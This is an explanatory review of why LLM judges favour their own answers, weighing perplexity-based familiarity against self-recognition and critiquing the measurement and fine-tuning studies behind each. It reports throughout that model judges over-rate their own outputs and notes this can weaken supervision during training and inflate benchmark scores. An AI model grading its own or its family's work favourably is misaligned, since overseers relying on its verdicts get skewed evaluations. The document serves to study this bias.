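# Why LLM judges favour their own answers: perplexity, familiarity and self-recognition

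## How self-preference in LLM judges is defined and measured

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes the probability of each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. An LLM judge is a language model that scores an answer, or chooses the better of two, in place of a human grader. Human graders are slow and expensive, and LLM judges are a fairly good substitute. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) compared the verdicts of OpenAI's GPT-4 with those of human experts on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with the experts 85% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 81% of the time.

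Developers use LLM judges to rank models on benchmarks and to train models. In reward modelling, they train another model to maximise a reward based on the judge's verdicts. In self-refinement, a model grades its own draft and then revises it. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, also name the oversight of AI systems as a use. In many of these uses, the same model writes and judges the text. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, expect a judge's preference for its own writing to inflate the benchmark scores of models that resemble it and to weaken supervision during training. They also expect this preference to grow if a model learns from feedback that it generated itself.

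Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own model's outputs more than their quality warrants. Most of the difficulty is in determining what their quality warrants.

### Reading a preference from a judge

Judges work in two main formats. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees a question with two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it sees one answer and scores it. Zheng and colleagues note that the number of pairs grows quadratically with the number of models (8 models make 28 pairs, 50 make 1,225). They also note that single scores can miss small differences between two answers and vary more than pairwise results when the judge model changes.

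A printed verdict hides how strongly the judge leaned, so researchers often look at the probabilities behind it. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, label the two answers "A" and "B" and take the probabilities that the judge gives to those two tokens at the point where it must announce its choice:

$$\text{score}_A = \frac{p(A)}{p(A)+p(B)}$$

If the judge gives "A" a probability of 0.6 and "B" a probability of 0.2, with the rest going to other tokens, the score for answer A is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. Token probabilities can also be used to grade a single answer. Panickssery and colleagues ask for a rating from one to five and average the five numbers, each weighted by its token's probability. A judge that puts 0.1 on "3", 0.2 on "4" and 0.7 on "5" therefore gives a rating of 4.6.

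The letter "A" also indicates an answer's position, and judges can favour an answer because of where it appears, which Zheng and colleagues call position bias. They had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, producing two very similar answers, and showed each pair to judges in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts in 65.0% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46.2% and Anthropic's Claude-v1 in 23.8%. On news summaries, Panickssery and colleagues found that swapping the order reversed GPT-4's preference 25% of the time, GPT-3.5's 58% and Llama 2's 89%. Those models are old, but *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), a benchmark for judges that read images as well as text, still finds order sensitivity, to widely varying degrees.

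If a judge favours whichever answer comes first, an experimenter who always puts the judge's own answer first will mistake this position bias for self-preference. The standard remedy is to show each pair in both orders and average the two scores. A judge that gives 0.9 to whatever comes first will score its own answer 0.9 in one order and 0.1 in the other, and the average of 0.5 shows no preference between the texts. Studies that record verdicts instead of scores need a rule for combining the two orders. Zheng and colleagues count a win only when an answer wins in both orders, while Chen and colleagues also count a win in one order and a tie in the other. The second rule can therefore produce a higher rate of self-votes for the same judge.

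### Perplexity

One proposed source of the lean is that a judge rewards text it finds predictable, and perplexity is the usual measure of predictability. For a model $M$, a user's prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ of $m$ tokens, it is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token:

$$\text{PPL}_M(y \mid x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m}\ln p_M(y_t \mid y_{<t},\, x)\right)$$

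Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the answer's tokens before token $t$. The formula includes the prompt because it affects which tokens are likely. For example, an answer is likely to start with "Paris" if the question is about the capital of France, but unlikely to if it is about frogs.

If a model gives the four tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the negative logarithms are 0.693, 0.693, 1.386 and 1.386. Their average is 1.04, and the perplexity is the exponential of that average, about 2.83. The model was roughly as uncertain at each step as if it were choosing among 2.83 equally likely tokens. A perplexity of 1 would mean that it gave every token a probability of 1.

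Suppose a second model gives the same four tokens probabilities of 0.25, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125. Its perplexity is 5.66, twice as high as the first model's. Perplexity depends on both the text and the model, so an answer can be familiar to one judge and unfamiliar to another. A model's own answers tend to be familiar to it because it writes by choosing tokens to which it assigns high probability. Wataoka and colleagues confirmed this for every judge whose perplexities they could compute. They could not compute them for GPT-3.5 or for GPT-4, which had the strongest self-preference in their study.

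### Preferring and recognising

Self-recognition is a model's ability to tell its own outputs from other text. Panickssery and colleagues use "self" empirically, to mean only that the same underlying model wrote the text. Neither self-recognition nor self-preference implies that the model has a sense of self. They point out that a model can prefer its own text, in this sense, without recognising it. For example, a judge might favour short paragraphs and also happen to write them. A judge could also pick out its own summary from every pair and still rate both summaries the same.

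Self-preference and self-recognition are separate, so they need separate questions. Panickssery and colleagues show the judge a pair of summaries and ask which is better, and in another prompt they show it a pair and ask which one it wrote. They read both answers from token probabilities in the same way, so they can check whether the judge prefers the summaries it identifies as its own.

### The first reports

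*G-Eval* (March 2023), a method for grading machine-written text with GPT-4, raised the possibility that such graders favour text by language models in general. In June, Zheng and colleagues looked for a narrower bias, a judge's preference for its own answers, which they called self-enhancement bias, a term from social psychology. They compared each model's win rate under LLM judges with its win rate under human judges. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than humans did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher. But both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. Because the data were limited and the differences small, Zheng and colleagues did not conclude whether the bias was real. They added that a proper test is difficult because it is hard to rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality.

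*LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators* (Liu, Moosavi and Lin, November 2023) examined how LLMs score summaries. Models from six families summarised 500 articles from each of two news collections, and 20 evaluators built on the same families scored the summaries. Evaluators tended to inflate the scores of summaries from their own underlying model, most clearly when they had no human-written summary for comparison.

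That result is partly explained by how these evaluators worked. Each one scored a summary by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens, rather than replying to a prompt with a verdict. If each of the $m$ tokens has weight $1/m$, the score equals $-\ln \text{PPL}$, so the evaluator necessarily favours text with low perplexity, which its own model's summaries usually have. The finding therefore carries over poorly to a judge that answers "A" or "B". Panickssery and colleagues add that the models in the study differed so much in ability that it was hard to control for the quality of the summaries.

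### When the judge is right

Every measure of self-preference has to account for answer quality, because a strong model that prefers its own answer to a weak model's is usually correct. Chen and colleagues tested this on questions with checkable answers in mathematics, general knowledge and programming, keeping only the cases where exactly one of the two answers was right. On the mathematics problems, when the largest Qwen and Llama judges chose their own answers, they were right over 95% of the time.

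This is weaker evidence of good judging than it sounds, because a judge that always chose its own answer would reach the same figure if its rivals were rarely right when it was wrong. The rivals here included some very small models. When the largest Qwen judge was wrong and its rival was right, it still chose its own answer 86% of the time. Its votes for itself were mostly right, but that seems to be more because it rarely made errors than because it could spot them.

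Separating bias from merit requires a standard against which to compare the judge's verdicts. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) use an oracle, meaning a source of correct verdicts such as an answer key or a panel of unrelated models. They define bias as the average probability with which the judge votes for itself, minus the share of cases in which its answer is better. For example, suppose a judge's answer is better in 60% of cases, and the judge votes for itself with probability 0.9 in those cases and 0.4 in the rest. Its average self-vote is 0.70, so its bias is +0.10. However, a judge can have a positive score even if it does not favour its own answers. A judge that tosses a coin votes for itself half the time, so if its answers are better in only 30% of cases, its bias is +0.20.

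Wataoka and colleagues used human votes as the standard instead. GPT-4 agreed with people in 94.5% of the cases where they preferred its answer, but in only 42.5% of the cases where they preferred the other model's. This gap of 52 percentage points was the largest among the eight judges in the study. Some of the gap may come from noise in the human votes. People chose GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of the 2,238 pairs, so even a small rate of careless votes against GPT-4 would account for a good part of the 278 pairs it lost.

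A third design holds the answer fixed and changes the judge. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, gave 620 clinical questions from practising physicians to eight current models, then had all eight rank the unlabelled answers in random order. Their main measure is the average rank that the seven outside judges gave an answer minus the rank that its own model gave it. A positive number means that the judge placed its own answer higher than the others did. They also compared scores on a five-point scale in the same way, and counted how often each judge ranked its own answer above a rival's. Four of the eight judges show how far the measures can diverge:

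| Judge | Own answer ranked above a rival's | Score bias (points out of 5) | Rank bias (places out of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | +0.02 | +0.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.7% | −0.75 | +2.22 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | +0.32 | +2.94 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.8% | 0.00 | +0.32 |

Opus appears to favour itself most by win rate, but the panel as a whole also ranked Opus first. Terra gives its own answers low scores yet ranks them near the top, because it marks every answer severely. Ranks remove the effect of that severity, which is why Ansari and colleagues prefer them. By rank, all eight judges favoured themselves, by 1.22 places on average.

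Even the rank measure needs careful interpretation, because the bias a model can show depends on where outside judges rank its answers. They placed Opus's answers at about 2.0 on average, so its bias could not have been much above 1, and its +0.97 is close to that maximum. They placed Qwen 3.8 27B's answers at about 7.0. A judge that ranked at random would place those answers at 4.5 on average and score +2.5, so a little randomness in Qwen's ranking could produce its +0.32. Randomness could not explain Sol's result, because Sol moved its own answers from about 4.7 to about 1.7, and random ranking would only move them to about 4.5. The outside judges were also all models, as blinded review by physicians was still incomplete.

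So at least some judges rank their own answers higher than outside judges do, even without seeing any names, but this comparison doesn't show why. An answer written by the judge's own model has low perplexity for the judge, makes the points the judge would have made, and is one the judge might recognise. Style and quality are also mixed together in generated text, as Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) observe in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*. On the familiarity account, the extra preference comes from the predictability of the text, whoever wrote it. On the recognition account, it comes from the judge identifying the text as its own. On the artefact account, most of the measured effect comes from answer quality and the judge's severity or uncertainty.

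## The case that judges favour text they find predictable

Wataoka and colleagues proposed the familiarity account in 2024. For it to hold, a judge's own answers must have low perplexity for that judge, and judges must rate predictable text higher than people would. If both are true, a judge will favour its own answers even if it doesn't recognise them, and it will favour another model's answer just as much when that answer is equally predictable.

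One exchange from their data shows the kind of difference they mean. A user typed "Please list the blue items." GPT-4 replied that, as a language model, it couldn't see the objects around the user, and then listed some common blue things. GPT-3.5 just listed blue things. The human voter chose GPT-3.5's answer, and so did GPT-3.5 as judge, but GPT-4 chose its own. Neither answer is wrong, but GPT-4's opens with a disclaimer that was presumably predictable to GPT-4 because it tended to write such disclaimers.

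### How far GPT-4 departed from human voters

Wataoka and colleagues took their human votes from 33,000 conversations on Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The conversations involved 20 models and more than 13,000 users between April and June 2023, according to LMSYS, the research group behind the site (*Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release*, 2023). Wataoka and colleagues had eight of those models judge the stored answers and excluded any case in which a judge failed to give its verdict in the requested format.

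Their bias metric comes from research on fair classifiers. A classifier's recall is the share of the truly positive cases that it catches, and a criterion called Equal Opportunity requires equal recall across groups. For example, a loan-approval program meets it if it approves creditworthy men and creditworthy women equally often. Wataoka and colleagues treat the human vote as the truth and compare the judge's recall on its own answers with its recall on rivals' answers:

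$$\text{Bias} = P(\text{judge picks own} \mid \text{voter picked own}) - P(\text{judge picks rival} \mid \text{voter picked rival})$$

A judge that always picks its own answer scores 1, and a judge that agrees with voters equally often in both situations scores 0. GPT-4 has a bias of 0.520, the difference between 0.945 and 0.425.

An example with invented numbers shows how far noise in the votes can inflate this metric. Suppose GPT-4's answer is truly better in 900 of 1,000 pairs, voters pick the better answer 85% of the time, and the judge always picks it.

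| | Voter picks GPT-4 | Voter picks rival |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's answer truly better (900) | 765 | 135 |
| Rival's answer truly better (100) | 15 | 85 |

Voters pick GPT-4 in 780 pairs, and the perfect judge agrees with them in 765, a recall of 0.981. They pick the rival in 220 pairs, and the judge agrees in only 85, a recall of 0.386. The difference is 0.59, which is higher than GPT-4's actual score, even though this judge has no bias. When one model nearly always deserves to win, most of the votes against it are mistakes, and a judge that doesn't repeat those mistakes appears to favour that model. The same judge would score 0 if the model's answer were better in half the pairs, and −0.59 if it were better in only 10%.

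The invented error rate of 15% is too high for the real data, because GPT-4 received 87.6% of the votes and could never receive more than 85% if voters erred that often at random. An error rate of 7% would fit. GPT-4's answer would then have to be better in about 94% of pairs, and a perfect judge would score 0.995 minus 0.472, or 0.52. So voter error of that size could by itself produce a score as high as the one Wataoka and colleagues reported.

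Nobody knows the true error rate, but 7% is plausible. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), a later paper on the site, compared samples of user votes with the verdicts of graduate students who fact-checked the answers. Users agreed with an expert 73% to 83% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 79% to 90%. Many disagreements between experts arose because the question had no single right answer, so those shouldn't count as errors. But the paper attributes most of the remaining gap to users who made mistakes or overlooked false statements. Users also gave GPT-4-Turbo a win rate of 81% against a small Llama 2 model, while the experts gave it 87% and 89%. Careless voting would shift the win rate in this direction.

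The bias also looks smaller when measured by GPT-4's total self-votes. GPT-4 chose its own answer in 2,012 of the 2,238 pairs (89.9%), and people chose it in 1,960 (87.6%). Roytburg and colleagues' measure, with the human votes as the standard, is the difference between those two shares, which is about 0.02 instead of 0.520. GPT-4 overruled the voters 160 times in its own favour and 108 times against itself. The smaller number has a weakness too, because a model that wins 88% of the human votes has little room to over-vote for itself. Still, two reasonable metrics differ so widely here that the 0.520 can't be taken as the size of GPT-4's bias.

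The metric also depends on how good the judge's own answers are, which affects the comparison between judges. The table shows the results beside each model's MT-Bench score from LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023), though GPT-4 graded that benchmark.

| Judge | MT-Bench score (out of 10) | Recall difference | Favours low perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.99 | 0.520 | not measurable |
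| GPT-3.5 | 7.94 | near zero | not measurable |
| Vicuna-13B | 6.39 | clearly positive | yes |
| Vicuna-7B | 6.00 | near zero | yes |
| Koala-13B | 5.35 | clearly positive | yes |
| OpenAssistant 12B | 4.32 | slightly negative | yes |
| Dolly 12B | 3.28 | slightly negative | doubtful |
| StableLM 7B | 2.75 | slightly negative | no |

The strongest model has the highest bias and the three weakest have negative bias, as we would expect from voter error. GPT-3.5 and Koala don't fit that pattern, so model strength doesn't fully explain the bias.

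### Comparing verdicts at the same perplexity

To test the role of perplexity, Wataoka and colleagues had each judge compute the perplexity of both answers in a pair, given the user's prompt, and took the difference. They sorted the pairs into bins by this difference. In each bin they counted how often the judge picked answer A and how often the human voters did.

The comparison with human votes is needed because predictable text is often better. An answer that wanders off the subject or breaks into gibberish is both surprising and bad, so a good judge should also somewhat prefer low perplexity. The evidence for the familiarity account is therefore that LLM judges respond to perplexity more strongly than people do.

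The researchers couldn't obtain perplexities for GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, which left six judges. Vicuna-13B, Vicuna-7B, Koala and OpenAssistant all favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than the human voters did. StableLM showed no clear tendency. It is the only exception named in the paper's main text, but a caption also lists Dolly.

Voter error affects this comparison too, because random votes pull the human win rate in every bin towards 50%. A judge that made fewer mistakes than the voters would show a steeper relationship between win rate and perplexity, even if it judged only on quality. That's unlikely to explain the result for OpenAssistant or Vicuna-7B, which were probably worse judges than the voters.

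To test whether self-preference goes beyond predictability, Wataoka and colleagues split each judge's verdicts into pairs that included its own answer and pairs between two other models, then compared win rates within the same perplexity bins. If a judge favours its own text for some reason other than predictability, its own answers should win more often than other models' answers in the same bin. They found no significant difference for any judge except Dolly and StableLM. They concluded that perplexity is the essence of the bias, and that judges prefer their own text because it is more familiar to them.

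This is the central result for the familiarity account, but it's weaker than the conclusion suggests. Wataoka and colleagues describe no statistical test behind "no significant difference", and failing to see a difference doesn't show that there is none. If a bin held 300 pairs, the margin of error on its win rate would be about six percentage points, enough to hide a modest preference. The two sets of pairs also overlap little. A judge's own answers mostly have low perplexity for it, so the bins where they are the less predictable answer probably hold few of them.

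This comparison also doesn't account for quality, because it includes no human votes. If a judge's own answers were worse than other models' answers of the same perplexity, an unbiased judge would choose its own less often, so equal win rates would be a sign of self-preference. Also, only two of the four judges that fit the pattern, Vicuna-13B and Koala, had shown a clear self-preference in the first place, so the other two had little self-preference to explain.

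Wataoka and colleagues repeated part of the analysis with Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 models to include more capable judges. Again, every judge responded to perplexity more strongly than people did. But the dataset had no human votes on these models' own answers, so the judges only graded answers they hadn't written. The follow-up therefore supports the claim that judges over-reward predictable text, but it can't show whether this explains a preference for their own answers.

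### Why training might produce this preference

Wataoka and colleagues trace the preference to how developers train language models. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across a huge collection of text, which lowers its perplexity on that text. Later training on human-approved conversations lowers its perplexity on those too. A text with high perplexity is therefore probably unlike anything common in the model's training data, and may come from a subject the model doesn't fully understand. On this explanation, a judge gives such a text a lower score because the text is unfamiliar to it.

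They acknowledge an apparent counterexample. GPT-4 had the broadest knowledge of the eight judges, so if ignorance caused the bias, it should have been the least biased, yet it had the strongest self-preference. In individual cases, they found that GPT-4 and the voters often disagreed about style rather than facts, as with the blue-items disclaimer and the handling of specialised subjects. They suggest that an advanced model has learned definite policies about how to answer and uses them to decide between answers of similar quality.

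This second explanation is plausible, but it makes low perplexity a by-product of the preference, not its cause. A judge that follows a policy rewards an answer for meeting a standard, and the answer has low perplexity because the judge would have written it to the same standard. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) names response style and the judge's later training data as two factors that influence self-preference. Either mechanism could produce that result.

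If perplexity causes the bias, a remedy proposed by Wataoka and colleagues could reduce it. It uses a panel of judges and gives each judge's verdict less weight on texts that have low perplexity for that judge.

### Predictable text by other authors

The familiarity account implies that judges over-reward predictable text even when they did not write it. Two other papers from 2024 tested this.

Ohi, Kaneko and colleagues (2024), in *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models*, had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 13B grade English sentences generated from structured data and corrections of ungrammatical sentences, all of which humans had already rated. The researchers put the human and model scores on the same scale and subtracted the human score from the model score to find how much the judge over-rated each text. They then computed the rank correlation between this over-rating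 and the text's log-probability. A correlation of 1 means that over-rating always rises with probability, and 0 means that the two are unrelated.

For the sentences generated from data, the correlation was 0.38 for GPT-3.5 and 0.17 for Llama 2. For the grammar corrections, it was 0.43 and 0.21. The correlation tended to be higher when the judge had to compare the text with its source. With GPT-3.5, for example, it was 0.43 for relevance to the data and 0.26 for fluency. A judge has some reason to link predictability with fluency, but much less to link it with relevance.

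One output read "The Motor sport of Vision is in Fawkham", a slightly garbled version of the name MotorSport Vision. People rated it 85 out of 100. Llama 2 gave it 2.46 out of 5 and ranked it 541st of 568 test sentences by probability. When Ohi and colleagues added eight strongly biased examples to the prompt, each with its human rating, the score rose to 4.32. Adding the examples also reduced Llama 2's overall correlation on this task from 0.17 to 0.02.

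Text length could explain some of the effect. The log-probability here is summed over the whole text, so it falls with every added token, whereas perplexity averages over tokens. A judge that marked long outputs more harshly than people do would show a positive correlation even if predictability did not affect its scores.

Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, did use perplexity. They took 100 news articles, each with 16 machine-written summaries that experts had already rated, and had GPT-4 rate the same summaries. The collection dates from 2021, before GPT-4 was available, so none of the summaries was GPT-4's own. The researchers grouped the summaries by rating and averaged their perplexity in each group. They did the same for the articles. These are the results for coherence, on which GPT-4 gave no summary a 1:

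| Coherence rating | Summary perplexity, GPT-4's ratings | Summary perplexity, experts' ratings | Article perplexity, GPT-4's ratings | Article perplexity, experts' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.15 | 6.80 | 8.32 | 7.67 |
| 3 | 7.60 | 6.58 | 8.09 | 7.73 |
| 4 | 6.44 | 6.37 | 7.72 | 7.81 |
| 5 | 5.34 | 6.36 | 6.51 | 7.63 |

Average perplexity is 2.81 lower for summaries GPT-4 rated 5 than for those it rated 2, while the same difference under the experts' ratings is 0.44. GPT-4 also gave higher ratings to summaries of more predictable articles, although an article's predictability is no merit of the summary. The experts' ratings show no such trend. Summaries often reuse an article's wording, so summary perplexity and article perplexity may partly measure the same thing. Stureborg and colleagues conclude that the bias towards a model's own text is one case of a broader familiarity bias.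 They note that they tested only OpenAI's models and did this analysis on a single collection.

Both papers used probabilities from another model, which leaves a gap where the familiarity account most needs support. Stureborg and colleagues measured perplexity with text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, and Ohi and colleagues used Llama 2's probabilities in place of GPT-3.5's. GPT-3.5's errors followed Llama 2's probabilities more closely than Llama 2's own errors did. That looks like a preference for text that is predictable to language models in general, which would help every fluent model, not only the judge's own. Familiarity can explain self-preference only if the judge favours text that is predictable to it in particular.

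Wataoka and colleagues used each judge's own perplexities, so their study doesn't have this gap. But text that is predictable to one model is often predictable to others too, and their analysis doesn't separate predictability to the judge from predictability to other models.

### What correlations leave open

All three studies are correlational. They sorted existing texts by predictability and looked at the verdicts, but none changed a text's perplexity while keeping its content and quality the same. A common cause therefore remains possible, since a conventional, well-organised answer is both easier to predict and easier to approve of. The human ratings only partly deal with this, because a model may favour conventional structure more than people do even if perplexity plays no role. The judges are also old, and Wataoka and colleagues could compare own and other text only for small open models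 from 2023.

Newer results are mixed. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that controlling for the judge's own probabilities cut its extra preference for models of the same family by 61%, though it warns that the probabilities and the preference may share a common cause. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that judges still favoured their own outputs among the most predictable quarter of texts, clearly on coding tasks but barely on health questions. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), which compared answers in different languages, found a correlation of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between perplexity and preference. Panickssery and colleagues, who argue that judges favour their own text because they recognise it, did run an intervention, in which they fine-tuned judges to recognise their own text and measured the effect on their preferences.

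## The case that judges favour text they recognise as their own

Training can improve a judge's ability to recognise its own text, so researchers can test whether this recognition causes the judge to prefer that text. If it does, a judge that gets better at spotting its own summaries should also favour them more. Panickssery and colleagues tested this prediction.

### Recognition and preference before any training

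The researchers took 1,000 news articles from each of two collections: XSUM, where the human-written summary is a single sentence, and CNN/DailyMail (CNN for short), where it is a few brief highlights. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 summarised every article in its collection's format. The researchers then standardised punctuation, capital letters and bullet points so that the model summaries looked like the human ones.

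Each pair contained the judge's own summary and one by another model or a human. The judge's score, for recognition or for preference, is the average probability it gave to its own summary, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Score | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM recognition | 0.672 | 0.535 | 0.514 |
| XSUM preference | 0.705 | 0.582 | 0.511 |
| CNN recognition | 0.747 | 0.481 | 0.505 |
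| CNN preference | 0.912 | 0.431 | 0.505 |

Before training, only GPT-4 had much ability to recognise its own summaries. Panickssery and colleagues report recognition accuracy above 50% for all three models and 73.5% for GPT-4. The table's GPT-4 figures differ a little, presumably because the table lists average probabilities instead of accuracy. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 barely beat 50%, both averaging about 0.51 over the two collections, and GPT-3.5 scored below chance on CNN.

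All three judges were best at telling their own summaries from human ones. That isn't surprising, since one of the human CNN highlights reads "Man says pickup truck was folded in half; he just has cut on face", and chat models rarely write like that. They were worse at telling their summaries from those of other models. Llama 2 couldn't distinguish its summaries from those of either GPT model, and GPT-3.5 had difficulty distinguishing its own from GPT-4's. GPT-4 was no better at telling its summaries from Llama 2's than from GPT-3.5's, although the researchers had expected recognition to be easier when the two writers were less alike.

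When a judge saw one summary at a time and had to say yes or no to having written it, its answers mostly reflected a general tendency towards yes or no, whatever the source. GPT-4's average confidence that it had written a summary stayed below 0.2 for every source, including itself, while GPT-3.5's and Llama 2's stayed above 0.7 for every source. Only GPT-4 could still tell authors apart to any useful degree in this format.

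In the table, self-preference roughly follows self-recognition. GPT-4 is highest on both, Llama 2 shows neither, and GPT-3.5 on CNN is below 0.5 on both. But three judges are too few to establish a pattern, and GPT-4 is also the best writer of the three, so some of its preference for its own text is deserved.

To measure the difference in quality, Panickssery and colleagues hired 20 annotators with humanities degrees to compare model summaries. GPT-4's won 57% of the time against GPT-3.5's and 63% against Llama 2's, and GPT-3.5's won 58% against Llama 2's. Each percentage comes from 300 judgements of 100 pairs. The researchers conclude that the judges, GPT-4 above all, favour themselves by more than the difference in quality. These percentages aren't directly comparable with the judges' scores in the table, which also cover pairs with a human summary, where every judge favoured itself most.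 When Roytburg and colleagues later repeated the judging with a control group, neither GPT model favoured its own summaries more than the controls.

The researchers also argue for bias without using human votes. Suppose GPT-4 gives itself 0.7 against GPT-3.5. If GPT-3.5 judged by the same standard, it would give itself 0.3. In their data, the two scores for a pair of models add up to more than 1, so on at least some articles each model prefers its own summary. This shows a bias of some kind, but two judges with different tastes would produce the same sum even if neither could recognise its own text.

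### Training a judge to recognise itself

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a modest set of examples. Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries. Each example was a recognition prompt with the correct answer, "1" or "2", and the training raised the probability of the correct token. To build the examples, they took 500 articles from one collection and paired the judge's summary of each with summaries from the two other models and the human. They kept the other 500 articles for testing, and also tried versions with only two or ten examples.

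After tuning on XSUM, GPT-3.5's recognition score on new XSUM articles rose from 0.535 to 0.896, and its preference for its own summaries rose from 0.582 to 0.898. The change was larger on CNN, where the untuned model had slightly preferred other summaries to its own. Recognition there rose from 0.481 to 0.959 and preference from 0.431 to 0.970. None of the tuning examples included a question about which summary was better.

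The effect also carried over between collections. GPT-3.5 tuned on XSUM scored 0.738 for recognition and 0.750 for preference on CNN articles, and GPT-3.5 tuned on CNN scored 0.764 and 0.787 on XSUM. So the model hadn't just memorised what its one-sentence summaries look like. When the researchers plotted recognition against preference for each judge on each collection, the points lay close to a straight line. They take this linear relation as their main evidence that recognition drives preference, but they give no error bars or significance tests for it.

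The paper claims that both GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 passed 90% recognition after tuning on 500 examples. This is about right for GPT-3.5, which was correct on 94% of XSUM pairs and 99% of CNN pairs if we discard those where its answer changed with the order of the summaries. The paper's appendix doesn't support the claim for Llama 2, whose average recognition score after tuning was 0.454 on XSUM and 0.592 on CNN. Discarding order-dependent answers gives Llama 2 89% accuracy on XSUM, but on CNN it leaves only 7% of the pairs, and Llama 2 was right on slightly fewer than half of those.

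Some of the Llama 2 figures can't be correct. If a judge picks a different summary when the order is swapped, its confidence in its own summary was above 0.5 in one order and below 0.5 in the other, so its average for that pair is below 0.75. Llama 2 tuned on XSUM changed its choice on 92% of CNN pairs, so its overall average could be at most about 0.77, even if it was fully confident on the rest, but the appendix lists 0.793. Several other Llama 2 entries on CNN also exceed the maximum calculated this way, so the case rests on GPT-3.5.

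### The control tasks

Fine-tuning can change a model in ways unrelated to the task, and one of those changes might have raised both scores. To check this, Panickssery and colleagues tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on five other tasks. In three of them, the judge learned to pick the summary that was longer, had more vowels, or had a better Flesch-Kincaid readability score, which is based on the length of words and sentences. In the other two, it learned to answer "1" every time or to answer at random. The results below are for GPT-3.5, tested on the collection it was tuned on.

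| Tuning task | XSUM recognition | XSUM preference | CNN recognition | CNN preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own summary (500 articles) | 0.896 | 0.898 | 0.959 | 0.970 |
| Longer summary | 0.572 | 0.567 | 0.169 | 0.188 |
| More vowels | 0.600 | 0.598 | 0.176 | 0.171 |
| More readable | 0.405 | 0.399 | 0.617 | 0.629 |
| Always "1" | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Random | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.501 |

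Judges trained on tasks unrelated to authorship reportedly show the same linear relationship between self-recognition and self-preference as judges tuned for recognition. The researchers treat this as evidence against a confounder, since on their reading whatever changes recognition also changes preference.

The last two rows add nothing to that, because both judges would fall on the line whether or not recognition affects preference. A judge that always answers "1" scores exactly 0.5 on any question when both orders are averaged. The randomly tuned GPT-3.5 changed its choice with the order on every pair, so it scores 0.5 too.

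The length, vowel and readability rows are more of a problem for the recognition account, because their recognition and preference scores never differ by more than 0.02. For example, the GPT-3.5 judge that had learned to pick the longer CNN summary chose its own 17% of the time when asked which summary it wrote, and 19% of the time when asked which it preferred. The simplest explanation is that it picked the longer summary both times, and that GPT-3.5's CNN summaries are usually the shorter ones. The vowel judge's scores are nearly the same as the length judge's, as we'd expect, since longer texts have more vowels.

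The recognition, preference and control prompts differ in little more than the question. All three use the same system message, show an article followed by two summaries, and ask for a reply of only "1" or "2". A model trained on hundreds of such prompts, with one rule determining every answer, may well keep applying that rule when the question changes.

If that happened with the length judge, it probably happened with the recognition judge too. It would have learned to pick GPT-3.5's summary and kept picking it when asked which summary was better. Its preference would then match its recognition perfectly, and we would learn little from the match about why an untuned judge favours its own text.

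Some evidence suggests that recognition tuning did more than teach the judges a habit of picking one of two summaries. Panickssery and colleagues also had the tuned judges rate one summary at a time from one to five, a different task with a different prompt, and such a habit can't by itself explain the results. They turned each pair of ratings into a share, where 0.5 means equal ratings. After recognition tuning on XSUM, GPT-3.5's share against human summaries on that dataset rose from 0.528 to 0.753, equivalent to rating its own summaries about three times as high. Its share against summaries by Anthropic's Claude 2, which weren't in the training pairs, rose from 0.499 to 0.598.

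But part of the rise was not specific to tuning on recognition. The judge tuned on readability also scored higher against human summaries after tuning, at 0.617. When the researchers instead tuned the judges on CNN and tested them on XSUM, the recognition judge scored 0.658 against human summaries, not far above the readability judge's 0.623.

General confidence is another possible third factor, since tuning made the judges more decisive. Suppose a judge gives its own summary 0.6 in 70% of pairs and 0.4 in the rest. Its score is 0.54. If it makes the same choices more confidently, giving 0.95 and 0.05 instead, its score rises to 0.68, though it still prefers the same summary in every pair. If it makes similar choices on both questions, both scores will rise together. Confidence alone can't explain the GPT-3.5 result, however, because on CNN its preference went from slightly against its own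 summaries to almost always for them, and extra confidence would have pushed it further against them.

The idea that tuning only teaches a judge to notice style has a similar limit, because noticing style better doesn't explain why a judge would prefer one style to another. Something in the training made GPT-3.5 prefer its own style, and the question is whether the preference came from the idea that the text was its own or simply from hundreds of examples in which that style was the right answer.

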